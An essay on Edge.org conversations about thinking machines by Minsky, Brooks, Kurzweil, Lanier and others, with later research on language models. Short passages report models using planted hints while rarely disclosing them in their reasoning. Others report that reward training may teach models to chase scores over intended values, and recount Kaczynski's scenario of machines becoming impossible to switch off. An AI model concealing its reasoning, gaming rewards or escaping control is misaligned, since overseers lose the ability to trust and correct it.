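# Edge.org conversations on minds and machines, 1997 to 2001

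## Edge and the state of artificial intelligence around 2000

Edge is a website on which the American literary agent John Brockman began publishing talks and essays by scientists and technologists at the end of 1996. Over the next five years, several contributors discussed whether machines could think, when that might happen, and what it would mean for people. Most of the discussion came from five of them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based his arguments on a theory of how minds work, while Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, drew on the robots he built. George Dyson, a historian of science, described machines as part of the longer history of evolution. Ray Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for the blind, projected trends in computing into the coming century. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician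 who had helped to create virtual reality, thought those trends proved much less than Kurzweil supposed.

### The site and its circle

Edge grew out of the Reality Club, an informal group that met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts, museums and living rooms. Members presented their work expecting the others to challenge it, in discussions that Edge describes as "rigorous and sometimes impolite". The club took its motto from the artist James Lee Byars, who in 1971 picked out the hundred most brilliant minds he could think of. He wanted to lock them in a room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. When he telephoned them, seventy hung up. Brockman thought the web could make the plan workable, and he kept the name "Reality Club" for the part of the site where invited readers answered a talk or essay. Nieman Reports dates the move online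 to 1997, and Edge dates it to 1996. The New York Times' *In an On-Line Salon, Scientists Sit Back and Ponder* (1997) reported the site's first anniversary on 30 December 1997, which puts the launch around the end of 1996, so the difference is small.

In 1959 the British writer C. P. Snow described literary intellectuals and scientists as two cultures that did not speak to each other, and he later hoped for a third culture in which they would. Brockman borrowed the phrase for a different idea, about the people he published. In Edge's *The Emerging Third Culture*, a 1991 essay that became the introduction to his 1995 book *The Third Culture*, he wrote that scientists had stopped waiting for the literary intellectuals and were taking their ideas straight to the public. He also had a commercial interest in this, since he sold scientists' books to publishers, and he acknowledged that some of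 the people in the 1995 book were clients of his agency.

For that book Brockman taped his conversations, turned the tapes into continuous narrative and cut his own questions. The speakers read the transcripts and sometimes edited them. He warned readers not to mistake the result for the speakers' own writing. The talks on the site seem to have been made in much the same way. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) points to the tape recorder on the table in front of him, but the text is an unbroken monologue. Other contributions were essays from the start. Lanier (2000) wrote *One Half a Manifesto* for the Edge circle, and it drew fifteen replies from thirteen people, including Brooks and George Dyson.

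Anyone could read the archive, but only invited people could contribute. In a press article collected by Edge (1998), the economist Hal Varian comments on the appeal of such an arrangement: "Lists are about relative status." Brockman told Naughton (2012), who profiled him for the *Observer*, that he added a person when someone like Steven Pinker or Richard Dawkins told him to, and that he could not recall ever refusing. By then the list held 660 names, living and dead, of which 16.5% were women and few were continental Europeans or Asians. Those figures come from a decade after the conversations on machines, but the contributor lists in Edge's *All Conversations* show that the active group was small around 2000. Lanier, the two Dysons (George and his father, the physicist Freeman) and Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, reply in one discussion after another.

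Edge is therefore good evidence of what prominent people would argue in public, under their own names and against opponents who could reply, but poor evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believed, because nobody sampled them. Edge itself calls the ideas it presents speculative. This matters when contributors generalise about their colleagues. Lanier reported, without survey data, that most of his colleagues took it for granted that computers could one day be sentient. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* article by the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, describes a career at the centre of the same industry. Joy, who also had no survey data, had placed sentient robots in the realm of science fiction until 1998.

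### Artificial intelligence in the late 1990s

The best-known commercial products of AI research at the time were expert systems. Programmers built them by interviewing a specialist and writing down what they learned as if-then rules, which the program then applied to each new case. Expert systems had found applications in many fields by the late 1970s, but Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, blamed them for slowing progress on the theory of AI. Each worked on one specialised task. A chess program could not recognise printed text, a text recogniser could not prove a theorem, and a theorem prover could not play decent chess. None had common sense, and getting any two of them to work together was almost impossible.

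Minsky had run into the same difficulty in the 1960s, when he and the mathematician Seymour Papert tried to build a robot with eyes and hands. One researcher wrote a program that looked for the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden or faint, and some were part of a pattern on the surface. Another tried to pick out surfaces by texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. The group concluded that a robot would need several methods at once and some knowledge of when each one fails. Minsky thought programmers resisted this because they had been trained to find one good method and remove its last bug.

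Neural networks offered a different approach. They consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and they learn as experience or examples change those strengths, without anyone writing the rules. As a young man, Minsky had built such a machine from about four hundred vacuum tubes and forty magnetic clutches, and it simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. But it learned harder problems more slowly and some not at all, and a larger network sometimes did worse than a small one. He turned to designing methods of reasoning "from the top down". In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt found a reliable learning procedure for a simple class of networks. Interest revived in the 1980s, but networks still held a modest place in the field around 2000.

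AI programs of the time did best at recognising patterns. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, names neural networks, statistical models of sequences and simulated evolution as the usual methods in his specialty, pattern recognition. To show the field's progress, he compares a 1985 speech-recognition program, which cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of a thousand words and required a pause between words, with a 2001 program that cost $50, had a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words and recognised continuous speech. He also lists programs that read electrocardiograms, examined images of blood cells and guided cruise missiles. Kurzweil was an optimist about AI, but he called all of these programs narrow AI, which is consistent with Minsky's complaint. Lanier described the same record less kindly, saying that the industry had sold "expert systems" to one generation of programmers and was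 selling "intelligent agents" to the next.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was the most famous machine of the period and was narrower still. In May 1997 it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It examined around 200 million positions a second on specially designed chips and scored them by criteria that its engineers had worked out with the help of grandmasters. The match encouraged people who reasoned from computing power, because speed accounted for much of Deep Blue's success in a game that people had long treated as a test of intellect. It did not answer Minsky, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

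### Moore's law, strong AI and the Singularity

Three terms run through the Edge discussions, and the speakers did not always mean the same thing by them.

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In conversation, people applied it loosely to computing power per dollar and gave different doubling times. Lanier gave eighteen months, and Kurzweil gave twelve, reasoning that every two years a chip held twice as many transistors and each ran twice as fast, so its power quadrupled. A millionfold gain, the figure that both Lanier and Joy used, takes about twenty doublings (2²⁰ is roughly 1.05 million), which would take forty years at Moore's pace, thirty at Lanier's and twenty at Kurzweil's.

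The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for a claim he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. In his introduction to *Consciousness is a Big Suitcase* (Minsky 1998), Brockman used it for the view that a computer model of the brain could explain the brain's cognitive abilities, and said Minsky believed that machines can in principle do everything a conscious human being can do. On Edge the term usually had this second meaning, which concerns what a machine can do. Searle's claim concerned what, if anything, the machine understands or experiences, so a person could accept one claim and deny the other.

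Kurzweil used "the Singularity" to mean the time when machine intelligence, merged with human intelligence, outweighs the purely biological kind. He did not coin the term or claim to have done so. In physics a singularity is a point at which quantities such as density become infinite. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann applying the word to history, saying that technical progress seemed to be nearing a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in which a machine clever enough to design a cleverer one would begin a series of such improvements. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word with this mechanism in a 1993 essay that expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By November 2000 Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, could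 tell a mailing list that Lanier was attacking "Singularitarian thinking" and expect readers to know the term. Vinge had stressed that nobody could see past the event, but Kurzweil wanted to describe human life after it.

### Bill Joy's warning

Joy's article, in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, brought these ideas to a much larger public. He traced it to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil argued that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was, he discovered, by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski supposed that people would hand over decisions to machines one at a time, because the machines decided better, until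 society was too complicated to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, he wrote, it would belong to a small elite that no longer needed everyone else. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but still found some merit in his reasoning.

Joy's own argument concerned three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices atom by atom) and robotics. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a robot that can copy itself may multiply. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the newer technologies would need little more than knowledge, which companies were already developing for profit. Small groups or even individuals might then be able to cause destruction on a scale that only states had managed before.

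Joy based the date on Moore's law. He had expected chips to reach their physical limits around 2010, but in 1999 a physicist persuaded him that circuits made of single molecules were practical. He then foresaw another thirty years of growth, with machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by then, and that it would be a small step from there to robots that made evolved copies of themselves.

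The weakest part of the article's argument is the step from computing power to intelligence. Joy explains where the computing power will come from but not who will write the software that makes it intelligent. He admits that in all his years designing software and processors he never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and that what he built was fragile. His worry about engineered diseases does not depend on this step. Neither does Kaczynski's passage about dependence, which requires only that machines make decisions well enough for people to stop checking them.

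Joy thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. He conceded that inspectors would find it harder to police technologies with no clear line between civilian and military use. The precedent is weaker than he allowed, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and kept running a large secret weapons programme.

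Markoff (2000) reported on 13 March, before Joy's article reached newsstands, that Joy had broken ranks with a habitually optimistic industry. In a reply, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Lanier and Kurzweil both answered Joy on Edge. Lanier expected bad software to hinder the superior machines. Kurzweil agreed about the dangers but thought no company could stop. For example, he argued that Joy's employer, Sun, would go out of business if it gave up building more powerful computers.

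### The dates of the texts

Two of the main texts carry misleading dates. Edge dates Lanier's essay 10 November 2000, but it was online by September. Kurzweil cites a comment that Brooks made on it on 25 September, and Leitl (2000), in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, copied the text to a mailing list on 29 September. Kurzweil's direct reply to Lanier is dated 29 July 2001.

*The Singularity* is harder to date. Edge gives 24 March 2001, but a copy of its reply page, with responses by Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), is dated 25 March 2002. Kurzweil was born in February 1948 and says in the talk that he is 53, so he gave it between February 2001 and February 2002. Forrest Sawyer, a journalist, calls the piece Edge's "latest missive", which suggests it was new when he replied. Brockman probably recorded the talk in 2001 or very early in 2002 and published it in March 2002, and the year on the Edge page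 is probably an error.

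## Evidence from theory: Marvin Minsky on consciousness, emotion and goals

Minsky wanted to build thinking machines by working out how people think. In a conversation with Brockman in February 1998, two years before Joy's article, he offered a theory of the mind and very few experiments to back it. He began by complaining that psychologists still relied on words coined long before anyone knew how to describe a complicated process. He thought computer science had now made such descriptions possible.

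### Suitcase words and resourcefulness

A suitcase word covers many different things, but people treat it as the name of a single thing. One of Minsky's examples was "memory". The psychology books of his student days tried to explain it with rules like Newton's laws, but he supposed that hundreds of brain centres store things in different ways, some for a moment and some for years. The worst case was "consciousness", which people use to ask whether you noticed that you smiled, know what room you are in, or were following your own sentence. He guessed that the word covers "perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms". He thought consciousness seemed mysterious because it was so complicated, whereas philosophers thought it was too simple to analyse.

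Minsky did not list the mechanisms. He came closer in a draft chapter of his later book *The Emotion Machine*. *Part IV. Consciousness* (Minsky, 2005) describes a woman called Joan who hears a car while crossing a street, hesitates, runs, and afterwards remembers her injured knee and wonders what her friends would have thought if she had died. Minsky names 27 things Joan did, including noticing, planning, recollecting and imagining other people's thoughts, and calls this the start of a much longer list.

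Minsky offered an explanation of why consciousness might feel like one thing even if it is a jumble. He proposed that when people run into an obstacle, they start several high-level processes together. These use recent memories, work one step at a time, describe things in symbols or words, and draw on the person's models of herself. If some part of the brain detects when all of these are running, a person might attach the word "aware" to the detector's signal and come to believe that it stands for a single entity. Minsky cited no evidence that the detector exists, and he admitted that another person might choose a different list of features.

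Minsky would rather have talked about resourcefulness. A person who gets stuck usually finds another way, whereas a computer program crashes. He explained this with the example of a telephone, which he thought a person represents in perhaps a dozen ways. One representation is of its shape, which is a dumbbell. Another is of its function, which is that you talk into one end and listen at the other, and a third is of its purpose, which is to reach somebody far away. To use it, you also need to know where your mouth and ears are, and what the person at the other end already knows. You may need to know where to get one, too. In Minsky's lifetime, people went from renting telephones from AT&T to buying them like groceries. If one representation doesn't help with a problem, another may. *Part VI. Common Sense*, another 2005 draft chapter, returns to the telephone and calls a set of such parallel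 representations a "panalogy".

Minsky was suspicious of elegant theories. He accused psychologists of "physics envy" and said he assumed that any theory of knowledge that took only a few statements was almost sure to be wrong. If knowledge were that simple, he argued, our ancestors could have discovered relativity while they were still like worms.

Large language models are hard to reconcile with this rule. Engineers train a neural network mainly to predict the next piece of a text, then refine it with further rewards. The objective fits on one line and the network's design on a few pages, yet the resulting systems can write programs, prove theorems and answer all of Minsky's questions about telephones. As late as 2005, Minsky wrongly held that neural networks could not manage reflective thinking, because they store what they learn as numbers that other parts of a system can hardly use.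 The joke about worms also fails, since a simple principle may yield nothing until somebody applies it with enormous amounts of data and computation.

A short procedure for training a network does not provide a short theory of the knowledge it produces. A trained network contains billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can explain in a few sentences how it represents a telephone, which it may well do in a dozen ways.

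The success of these networks also doesn't show how people think. They learn from far more text than any child hears, and a brain may reach similar abilities in a different way. Even Kurzweil, who liked general laws, denied on Edge that the brain is one big neural net, and described hundreds of regions with different types of neurons and different wiring. He did think the initial design was fairly compact, and estimated that the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. Describing the brain's connections, he estimated, would take a million times as much. But even 23 million bytes is much longer than Newton's laws, so Minsky may still be right about people.

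### A machine that feels nothing

Minsky complained that many philosophers believe there could be a machine that works and behaves just like a brain but experiences nothing. If so, feelings do not result from what happens in brains and must be nonphysical, with no causes or consequences. He thought this argument assumed its conclusion. Its proponents start from the premise that nobody can physically detect feelings, then call the unfeeling machine "logically possible", but to be sure of that, they would first have to show that no materialist theory could explain experience. When he pressed philosophers on this, they usually said they could not imagine how any theory could, and he named the fallacy "incompetentium".

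The best-known case for the possibility is in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers imagined a zombie twin, a being identical to him molecule for molecule, which says and does everything he does but has no experience. He could find no contradiction in this description, and he held that anyone who calls it impossible has to produce one. He thought nobody would, because a physical explanation covers only how parts are arranged and what they do. That is enough to explain how a brain recognises a face or reports a thought, but not why doing these things should feel like anything.

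Minsky's charge of circularity therefore fits the students and colleagues he describes better than it fits Chalmers, who argues from what physical explanations can deliver. But the charge still has some force against Chalmers. A description may seem consistent only because the person considering it knows too little. Someone who has never seen the proof, for example, can easily imagine that there is a largest prime number. Chalmers replied to such worries that he meant what an ideal reasoner could conceive, but nobody can check what an ideal reasoner would conclude about the brain. He also acknowledged that his view has an awkward consequence, since his zombie twin would write the same book about consciousness for the same physical reasons, and his experience therefore seems to play no part in explaining why he believes he has it.

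When Minsky answered Chalmers directly in 2005, he said that Chalmers took experience to be plain and direct, and so expected a compact explanation of it. Minsky thought people should first unpack the suitcase and explain each item. This does not quite answer Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers could accept all 27 of Joan's activities and still ask whether each could go on without experience. Minsky has to show that nothing is left over once he has explained them all, but he only asserts it.

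This dispute matters less for machines than one might expect, because Chalmers and Minsky both supported strong AI. Chalmers thought zombies were logically possible but ruled out by the actual laws of nature, and in the same book he argued that a computer organised in the same way as a brain would have the same experiences.

### Lanier's circle and the replies to it

Lanier took the other side. He recalled debates in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett, or someone like him, would call experience an illusion, created because one part of a machine has to model the rest. Lanier would reply that "even illusion is itself experience". Minsky admired Dennett and held a related view, so the reply applies to him too, but it weakens his position only to a limited extent because he never denied that people feel things. Minsky thought people were mistaken in finding their feelings simple and direct,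 and a person can be wrong about how an experience is put together and still have it.

Lanier then turned to morals, asking readers to picture a "circle of empathy" that each person draws around himself or herself. Whatever is inside deserves empathy, rights and treatment as a near equal, and matters more than whatever is outside. Roughly speaking, liberals want to widen the circle and conservatives to shrink it. Lanier thought that where to draw the line was ultimately a matter of faith and could not be settled by argument. He chose to leave computers out, which he said some of his colleagues resented. He had a low opinion of people's ability to judge such things by looking, and cited dog shows as a reason to doubt that the arrival of a superior machine would be obvious.

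In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) also describes how people make eye contact with dogs, copy the tilt of their heads and grieve when they die. People seldom treat objects this way, but visitors off the street did engage like this with Kismet, a robot with an expressive face from his laboratory. Their behavior is evidence of which things people count as fellow beings, but not of what, if anything, Kismet felt.

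Brooks, whose robots had no central model of the world of the kind Minsky favoured, called Lanier "a closet Searlean" in his reply to him, and Kurzweil quoted the remark with approval. Searle's view rests on a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules, which he uses to match the Chinese symbols that come in and send out others. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

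Some critics objected that a robot would connect its symbols with the world. *The Robot Reply* (Lee, 2002) reproduces Searle's answer that there would still be no understanding, even if some of the man's symbols came from a television camera and others moved the robot's legs, all without his knowledge. Searle concluded that minds depend on causal powers that brains have but a program by itself does not. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, the roboticist complained that this view makes feelings "exude in some mysterious and undefined way" from the substance of the brain. He suggested instead that an entity able to attribute feelings to others could also attribute them to itself.

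The label fits Lanier in part. Like Searle, he did not accept that the right program or behaviour would be enough for consciousness, but Searle thought he had a conclusive argument, while Lanier openly appealed to faith. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier criticised the popular story in which someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips and the person supposedly stays conscious throughout. Chalmers used a version of this story to defend machine consciousness. Kurzweil thought Searle and Lanier both assumed their conclusion. He wrote that computers could already imitate a neuron, or even a sizeable cluster of them, in great detail, and asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle.

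Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that experience is real and important. But he held that no conceivable device could detect it for certain without philosophical assumptions built into it, since we can observe only the behaviour and brain activity of others. If so, Kurzweil cannot prove that a machine has experience, and Lanier cannot disprove it. This view also put Kurzweil at odds with Minsky, who expected better theories and instruments to resolve the problem.

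The question has since become a matter of company policy. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, though the company was highly uncertain whether they have moral status, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026).

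### Emotions and goals

Minsky's account of emotion is the easiest place to examine his claim that nothing is left over. Minsky (2008) said he saw feeling as simple and reasoning as the mystery, the opposite of how most people treat them. In the 1998 conversation he described each emotional state as a different arrangement of the mind's resources. The parts of the mind that choose goals give the highest priority to avoiding certain things in a frightened person, and to finding food in a hungry one. Other systems may suppress long-range planning, which could be part of what people call panic.

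Minsky explains pain similarly. When a toe is pinched, getting rid of the pinch takes priority over every other goal. A person in pain finds it hard to describe the sensation but can talk at length about its effects, such as distraction, unfinished work and worry about letting people down. A dualist may object that this leaves out how hurting feels. Minsky answers that hurting consists of these changes and the person's clumsy attempts to sum them up. His proposal is clear, and researchers could look for the changes in a brain. Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument will say that the changes are effects of pain and that Minsky has described them instead of the feeling itself.

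Minsky's account of goals depends less on that quarrel. It begins with a hungry animal that tries things at random until it presses a lever and gets food. When it is hungry again, it presses similar levers, because it has learned a sub-goal, a new means to an end it already had. Minsky said most behaviourists studied this kind of learning, which does not explain where the original goal came from. Evolution can build in hunger, but people also acquire goals that serve no earlier goal, and he found that psychology books scarcely mentioned how.

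Minsky combined two older ideas. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had shown that young birds become attached to a parent, or to whatever moving thing they see at the right time, and follow it. Sigmund Freud had proposed that children take their values from the people they are attached to. Minsky conjectured that the mechanism that first kept infants close to their parents later acquired a second function. When someone a child is attached to praises the child, the child feels pride, and the child's current goal becomes a lasting value. When that person scolds the child, the child feels shame, and the goal becomes a taboo.

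Minsky (2005), in *Part II. Attachments and Goals*, illustrates this with a girl called Carol, who wants to fill a cup with mud. Her fork fails and her spoon works, so she learns to use a spoon without needing a teacher. When a stranger scolds her, she is frightened and runs away. She may learn to avoid the place, but her opinion of mud is unchanged. Then her mother tells her that she has made a disgraceful mess, and Carol learns that playing with mud was a bad thing to want. If her mother had praised her, she would have come to value it.

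Minsky argued that praise changes what a child wants only when it comes from someone the child is attached to. If praise alone were enough, any stranger could get children to do whatever he liked by changing what they wanted, and children with no defence would be less likely to survive. Later the child learns to predict what the absent parent would think. A child who can use that prediction to praise or blame herself has something like a conscience.

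Minsky acknowledged that nobody had found the brain machinery for any of this. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, on whom he relied, had good evidence that separation from a parent distresses children and that they attach themselves to people who respond quickly and intensely, even people who never feed them. This evidence supports the part about attachment but does not show that pride and shame create values through a special mechanism. An imaginary student in the chapter points out that compliments affect him even when they come from people he does not respect, and Minsky concedes that attachment can be only part of the explanation.

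Developers of language models also use approval to shape a system's behaviour. In training from human feedback, as companies practised it in 2025 and 2026, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers score better. Other models often do some of the judging, following written principles. As with Carol, the standards come from somebody else's praise and blame. But the raters are strangers to the model, and it has no attachment that would make only certain people's praise count. Instead, the developer's control of the training keeps outsiders from changing its values. Mathematically, the method also uses reward, like the lever. By Minsky's distinction, it might teach a model only that pleasing answers are a means to a high score, without giving it the values the raters had in mind.

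### Records of one's own thinking

Minsky thought that people are, in one sense, "not really conscious yet". In his account, being conscious of what you just did means having a record of doing it, but people usually cannot say how they did it. He argued that any machine that thinks effectively will need descriptions of what it has done recently and how this relates to its goals. Without them, it would keep repeating a failed attempt and could never work out what had gone wrong. Some programs already kept better records than people do, but they could not make use of them.

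Language models that work as agents keep such records as text. They write down their steps and the results, then read them back before acting again, which lets them try something else after a failure. Minsky was right to that extent. Whether they also have access to the processing that produces the text is a separate question.

The evidence so far is mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one study it describes, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggested that the model had information about itself that an observer could not get from its behaviour alone. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other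 models' probabilities. In other work, researchers planted hints about the answer in a question, and the models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning.

A more direct test is to change something inside the model and check whether the model detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey took the pattern of activity that represents a concept and added it to a model's internal activity. When the concept was text in capital letters, the model could report something overly intense and loud. Lindsey concluded that such models have limited, functional introspection in some circumstances, but cautioned that the set-up is unlike anything that occurs in their training or use.

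In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model asked whether a concept had been injected was most likely to answer "no" whether or not one had been, yet its intermediate layers carried signs that it had detected the change. With better prompts, accuracy rose to as much as 84%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the instructions for the model that grades the answers include a sample reply in which the tested model says it has no thoughts and so cannot detect any, which a model might say out of habit.

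Much of this would not have surprised Minsky, who expected accounts of one's own mind to be patchy and often wrong. He also warned that having access to information is different from knowing how to use it. But the findings limit what he can have meant by records. Models solve hard problems while giving unreliable accounts of how they did it, so effective thinking does not seem to require an accurate view of the underlying processing. By 2005 Minsky partly agreed, imagining a computer that stores snapshots of its entire state but looks at them only in emergencies because interpreting them is so tedious.

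### Rebuilding the mind

Minsky hoped that people would gain much better access to the workings of their own minds. "In another 20 or 50 years", he said, you would be able to put on a cap that showed what every neuron in your brain was doing. You would also need software to translate the output into your own way of representing things, because the raw detail would make no sense. He thought people would then become capable of genuine introspection and give up dualism. No such cap existed by 2018, the earlier of his dates, and the later one is 2048. Even a perfect cap might not persuade people to give up dualism, since Kurzweil could say that it showed only the brain activity that goes with experience.

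Minsky expected implants to follow the cap. Once nanotechnology matured, people would shop for accessories to the intellect, perhaps pills or devices in the back of the neck with billions of wires running into the brain. The devices would analyse what the neurons were doing and send summaries to other parts of the brain, so that people could know what had really caused them to act. They could then decide which of their emotions they liked and gradually rebuild themselves. Minsky thought most people would not bother because they like themselves as they are, though he called people "too shallow, slow, and ignorant".

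Minsky did not discuss any danger from machines in the conversation. The closest he came was describing a childhood fear of psychologists, who he assumed could make people do anything. He later decided that politicians and preachers had that power, and that understanding emotions would make them harder to exploit. His own theory gives some reason to doubt this, because if values depend on whose praise a person's brain responds to, a company that could read every neuron and send signals back might learn to pass for someone the person trusts.

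## Evidence from robots and evolution: Rodney Brooks and George Dyson

Brooks agreed with Minsky that a mind is made of many processes. He said Minsky was approaching the idea from the top down, while he himself built small pieces and put them together. Brooks talked to Brockman in November 1997, three months before Minsky did. He could cite working machines as evidence, and he doubted that a mind has a central controller.

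### Robots without a model of the world

As a young researcher at MIT, Brooks worked on getting a robot arm to move without hitting anything. Usually, the robot built a model of its surroundings from its sensors, a planner worked out a series of steps, and another program carried them out almost blindly. In *The Deep Question*, Brooks (1997) recalled that the few mobile robots of the time looked around, computed for fifteen minutes on a mainframe, moved a couple of feet and started again. This worked only if nothing else moved in the meantime.

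As the mathematics kept growing, Brooks decided that animals could not be doing anything like it, since an insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons. He worked out an alternative during a month in a house on stilts in southern Thailand, where his wife's relatives spoke no English and he had nothing to do but think. He reasoned that because only five or six neurons separate any two points in the brain, there must be many quick connections from sensing to action. He also reasoned that evolution must have begun with a few simple connections and added more, rather than rewiring everything, because every generation had to produce an animal that worked.

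Brooks built robots the same way, and his method became known as behaviour-based robotics. One layer might turn the robot away from anything close, a second might make it wander, and a third might send it towards something distant. Each layer directly links sensors to motors and can override the layers below it. None of them needs a map of the room.

Brooks's first robot ran on a tiny onboard processor. On the day he switched it on, it wandered around without hitting anything and avoided the people who walked up to it. He presented it at a seminar in Chantilly, France, where two senior roboticists at the back asked each other why this young man was throwing away his career. He had a videotape of the robot working, and he said it worked better than any other robot in the world, but critics called it a parlor trick that would not work anywhere else. Biologists mostly thought the design was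 obvious.

The critics had a point. A robot can avoid obstacles using only what its sensors detect at that moment, but to fetch a cup from another room it needs some record of things it cannot see. Brooks borrowed an example from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in which an ant's path along a beach is complicated because of the grains of sand, not because the ant is clever. Brooks hypothesised that human behaviour is largely like this too. His robot was good evidence for this view of ants, but weak evidence that it applies to people.

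Brooks acknowledged that by 1997 most laboratories used something like his layers at the bottom and kept a conventional planner on top to adjust them. He said the Pathfinder mission, which had landed on Mars that July, used his approach at the bottom level. Brooks wanted to do without the planner, and thought other researchers kept it because it was what they knew.

### Cog and the eraser

Brooks's group was also building Cog, a human-sized, human-shaped robot that sat in the laboratory. When it heard a sound, its eyes jumped towards the source and its head followed. People felt that it had a human presence, even the graduate students who had designed it and knew how little was inside.

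One of them, Cynthia Ferrell (later Breazeal), made a videotape to show how Cog's arms interacted with objects. On the tape, she and the robot seemed to take turns picking up a whiteboard eraser and putting it down, although nobody had programmed Cog to take turns. In Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, she wiggles the eraser and Cog reaches for it each time. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy* has a block instead of an eraser. In every version, Brooks explains that Ferrell was making the game without realising it, by doing things that set off the robot's simple reactions at the moments when it could respond.

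Brooks compared this to a mother who treats her child as slightly more capable than it is, which draws the child into behaviour it then learns. He thought people also did this with chimpanzees raised in human households, which pick up a little human culture. The tape is evidence that people can supply both sides of an exchange with a machine without noticing, even if they designed it. It does not show that Cog expected a turn, understood the game or learned anything from it. Ferrell could have tested this by skipping a turn to see whether Cog prompted her, but Brooks mentions no such test.

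### An idea as basic as computation

Brooks was still dissatisfied because the robots and artificial immune systems that researchers had modelled on biology came nowhere close to living things in robustness or performance. His "deep question" was whether all living systems depend on some organising idea that science had not yet found. He meant a concept comparable to computation, not a new force or substance. Alan Turing defined computation in the 1930s, and Brooks thought a late nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned it in two or three days.

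Brooks was looking for the missing idea in three ways. He studied how scientists had made such leaps before, searched for something common to the parts of biology that engineers could not copy, and tried to develop a mathematics for systems with many small processes and no central control. He distrusted comparisons between brains and the latest technology. In his childhood people compared the brain to a telephone exchange, and later to a digital computer. He was sure that some children's book now compared it to the World Wide Web. He admitted that the missing idea might be wishful thinking.

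In 2001 Brooks turned from building humanoid robots to studying what separates living from non-living matter, as he explained in a 2002 Edge talk, *Beyond Computation*. He was still criticising the comparison of minds to computers in a 2019 Edge talk, *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*.

The gap Brooks described was real, but it had other possible explanations, such as too little computing power, poor sensors or weak materials. Since then, ordinary computation with far more data has produced fluent language without any new idea about life. That makes his suspicion less convincing for language, though it may still be right about how animals move, heal and cope with damage.

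### From toys to humanoids

Brooks predicted that robots like his would be in consumer products "within a very small number of years", starting with toys. He imagined a stereo that adjusted its balance to wherever the listener sat, a bathroom mirror that turned to follow a face, and a bedroom guard that squirted intruders with water. He was not worried that these sounded frivolous, because engineers in 1950 would have laughed at the idea that a computer as powerful as their room-sized ENIAC would one day cost 40 cents and tell the time.

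The forecast was good. Sony began selling its robot dog Aibo in 1999, and iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded, made a robotic doll called My Real Baby with the toy company Hasbro in 2000. But the lasting success was iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, released in 2002. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted in July 2026, that the company has placed 55 million cleaning robots in homes. The first Roombas bumped into furniture, turned and carried on without a map, much as his early robots had. From 2015 iRobot also sold models that mapped the house, which is closer to the compromise he had resisted.

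Brooks has since become a prominent critic of the humanoid robots that companies want to put in homes and factories. Figure and Tesla plan to train theirs largely on video of people using their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he argues that both companies are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he writes, because engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. They could draw on long-established technology for recording and transmitting sounds, pictures and words, but nobody has developed anything similar for touch. He describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, but fumbles and takes about four times as long when her fingertips are anaesthetised.

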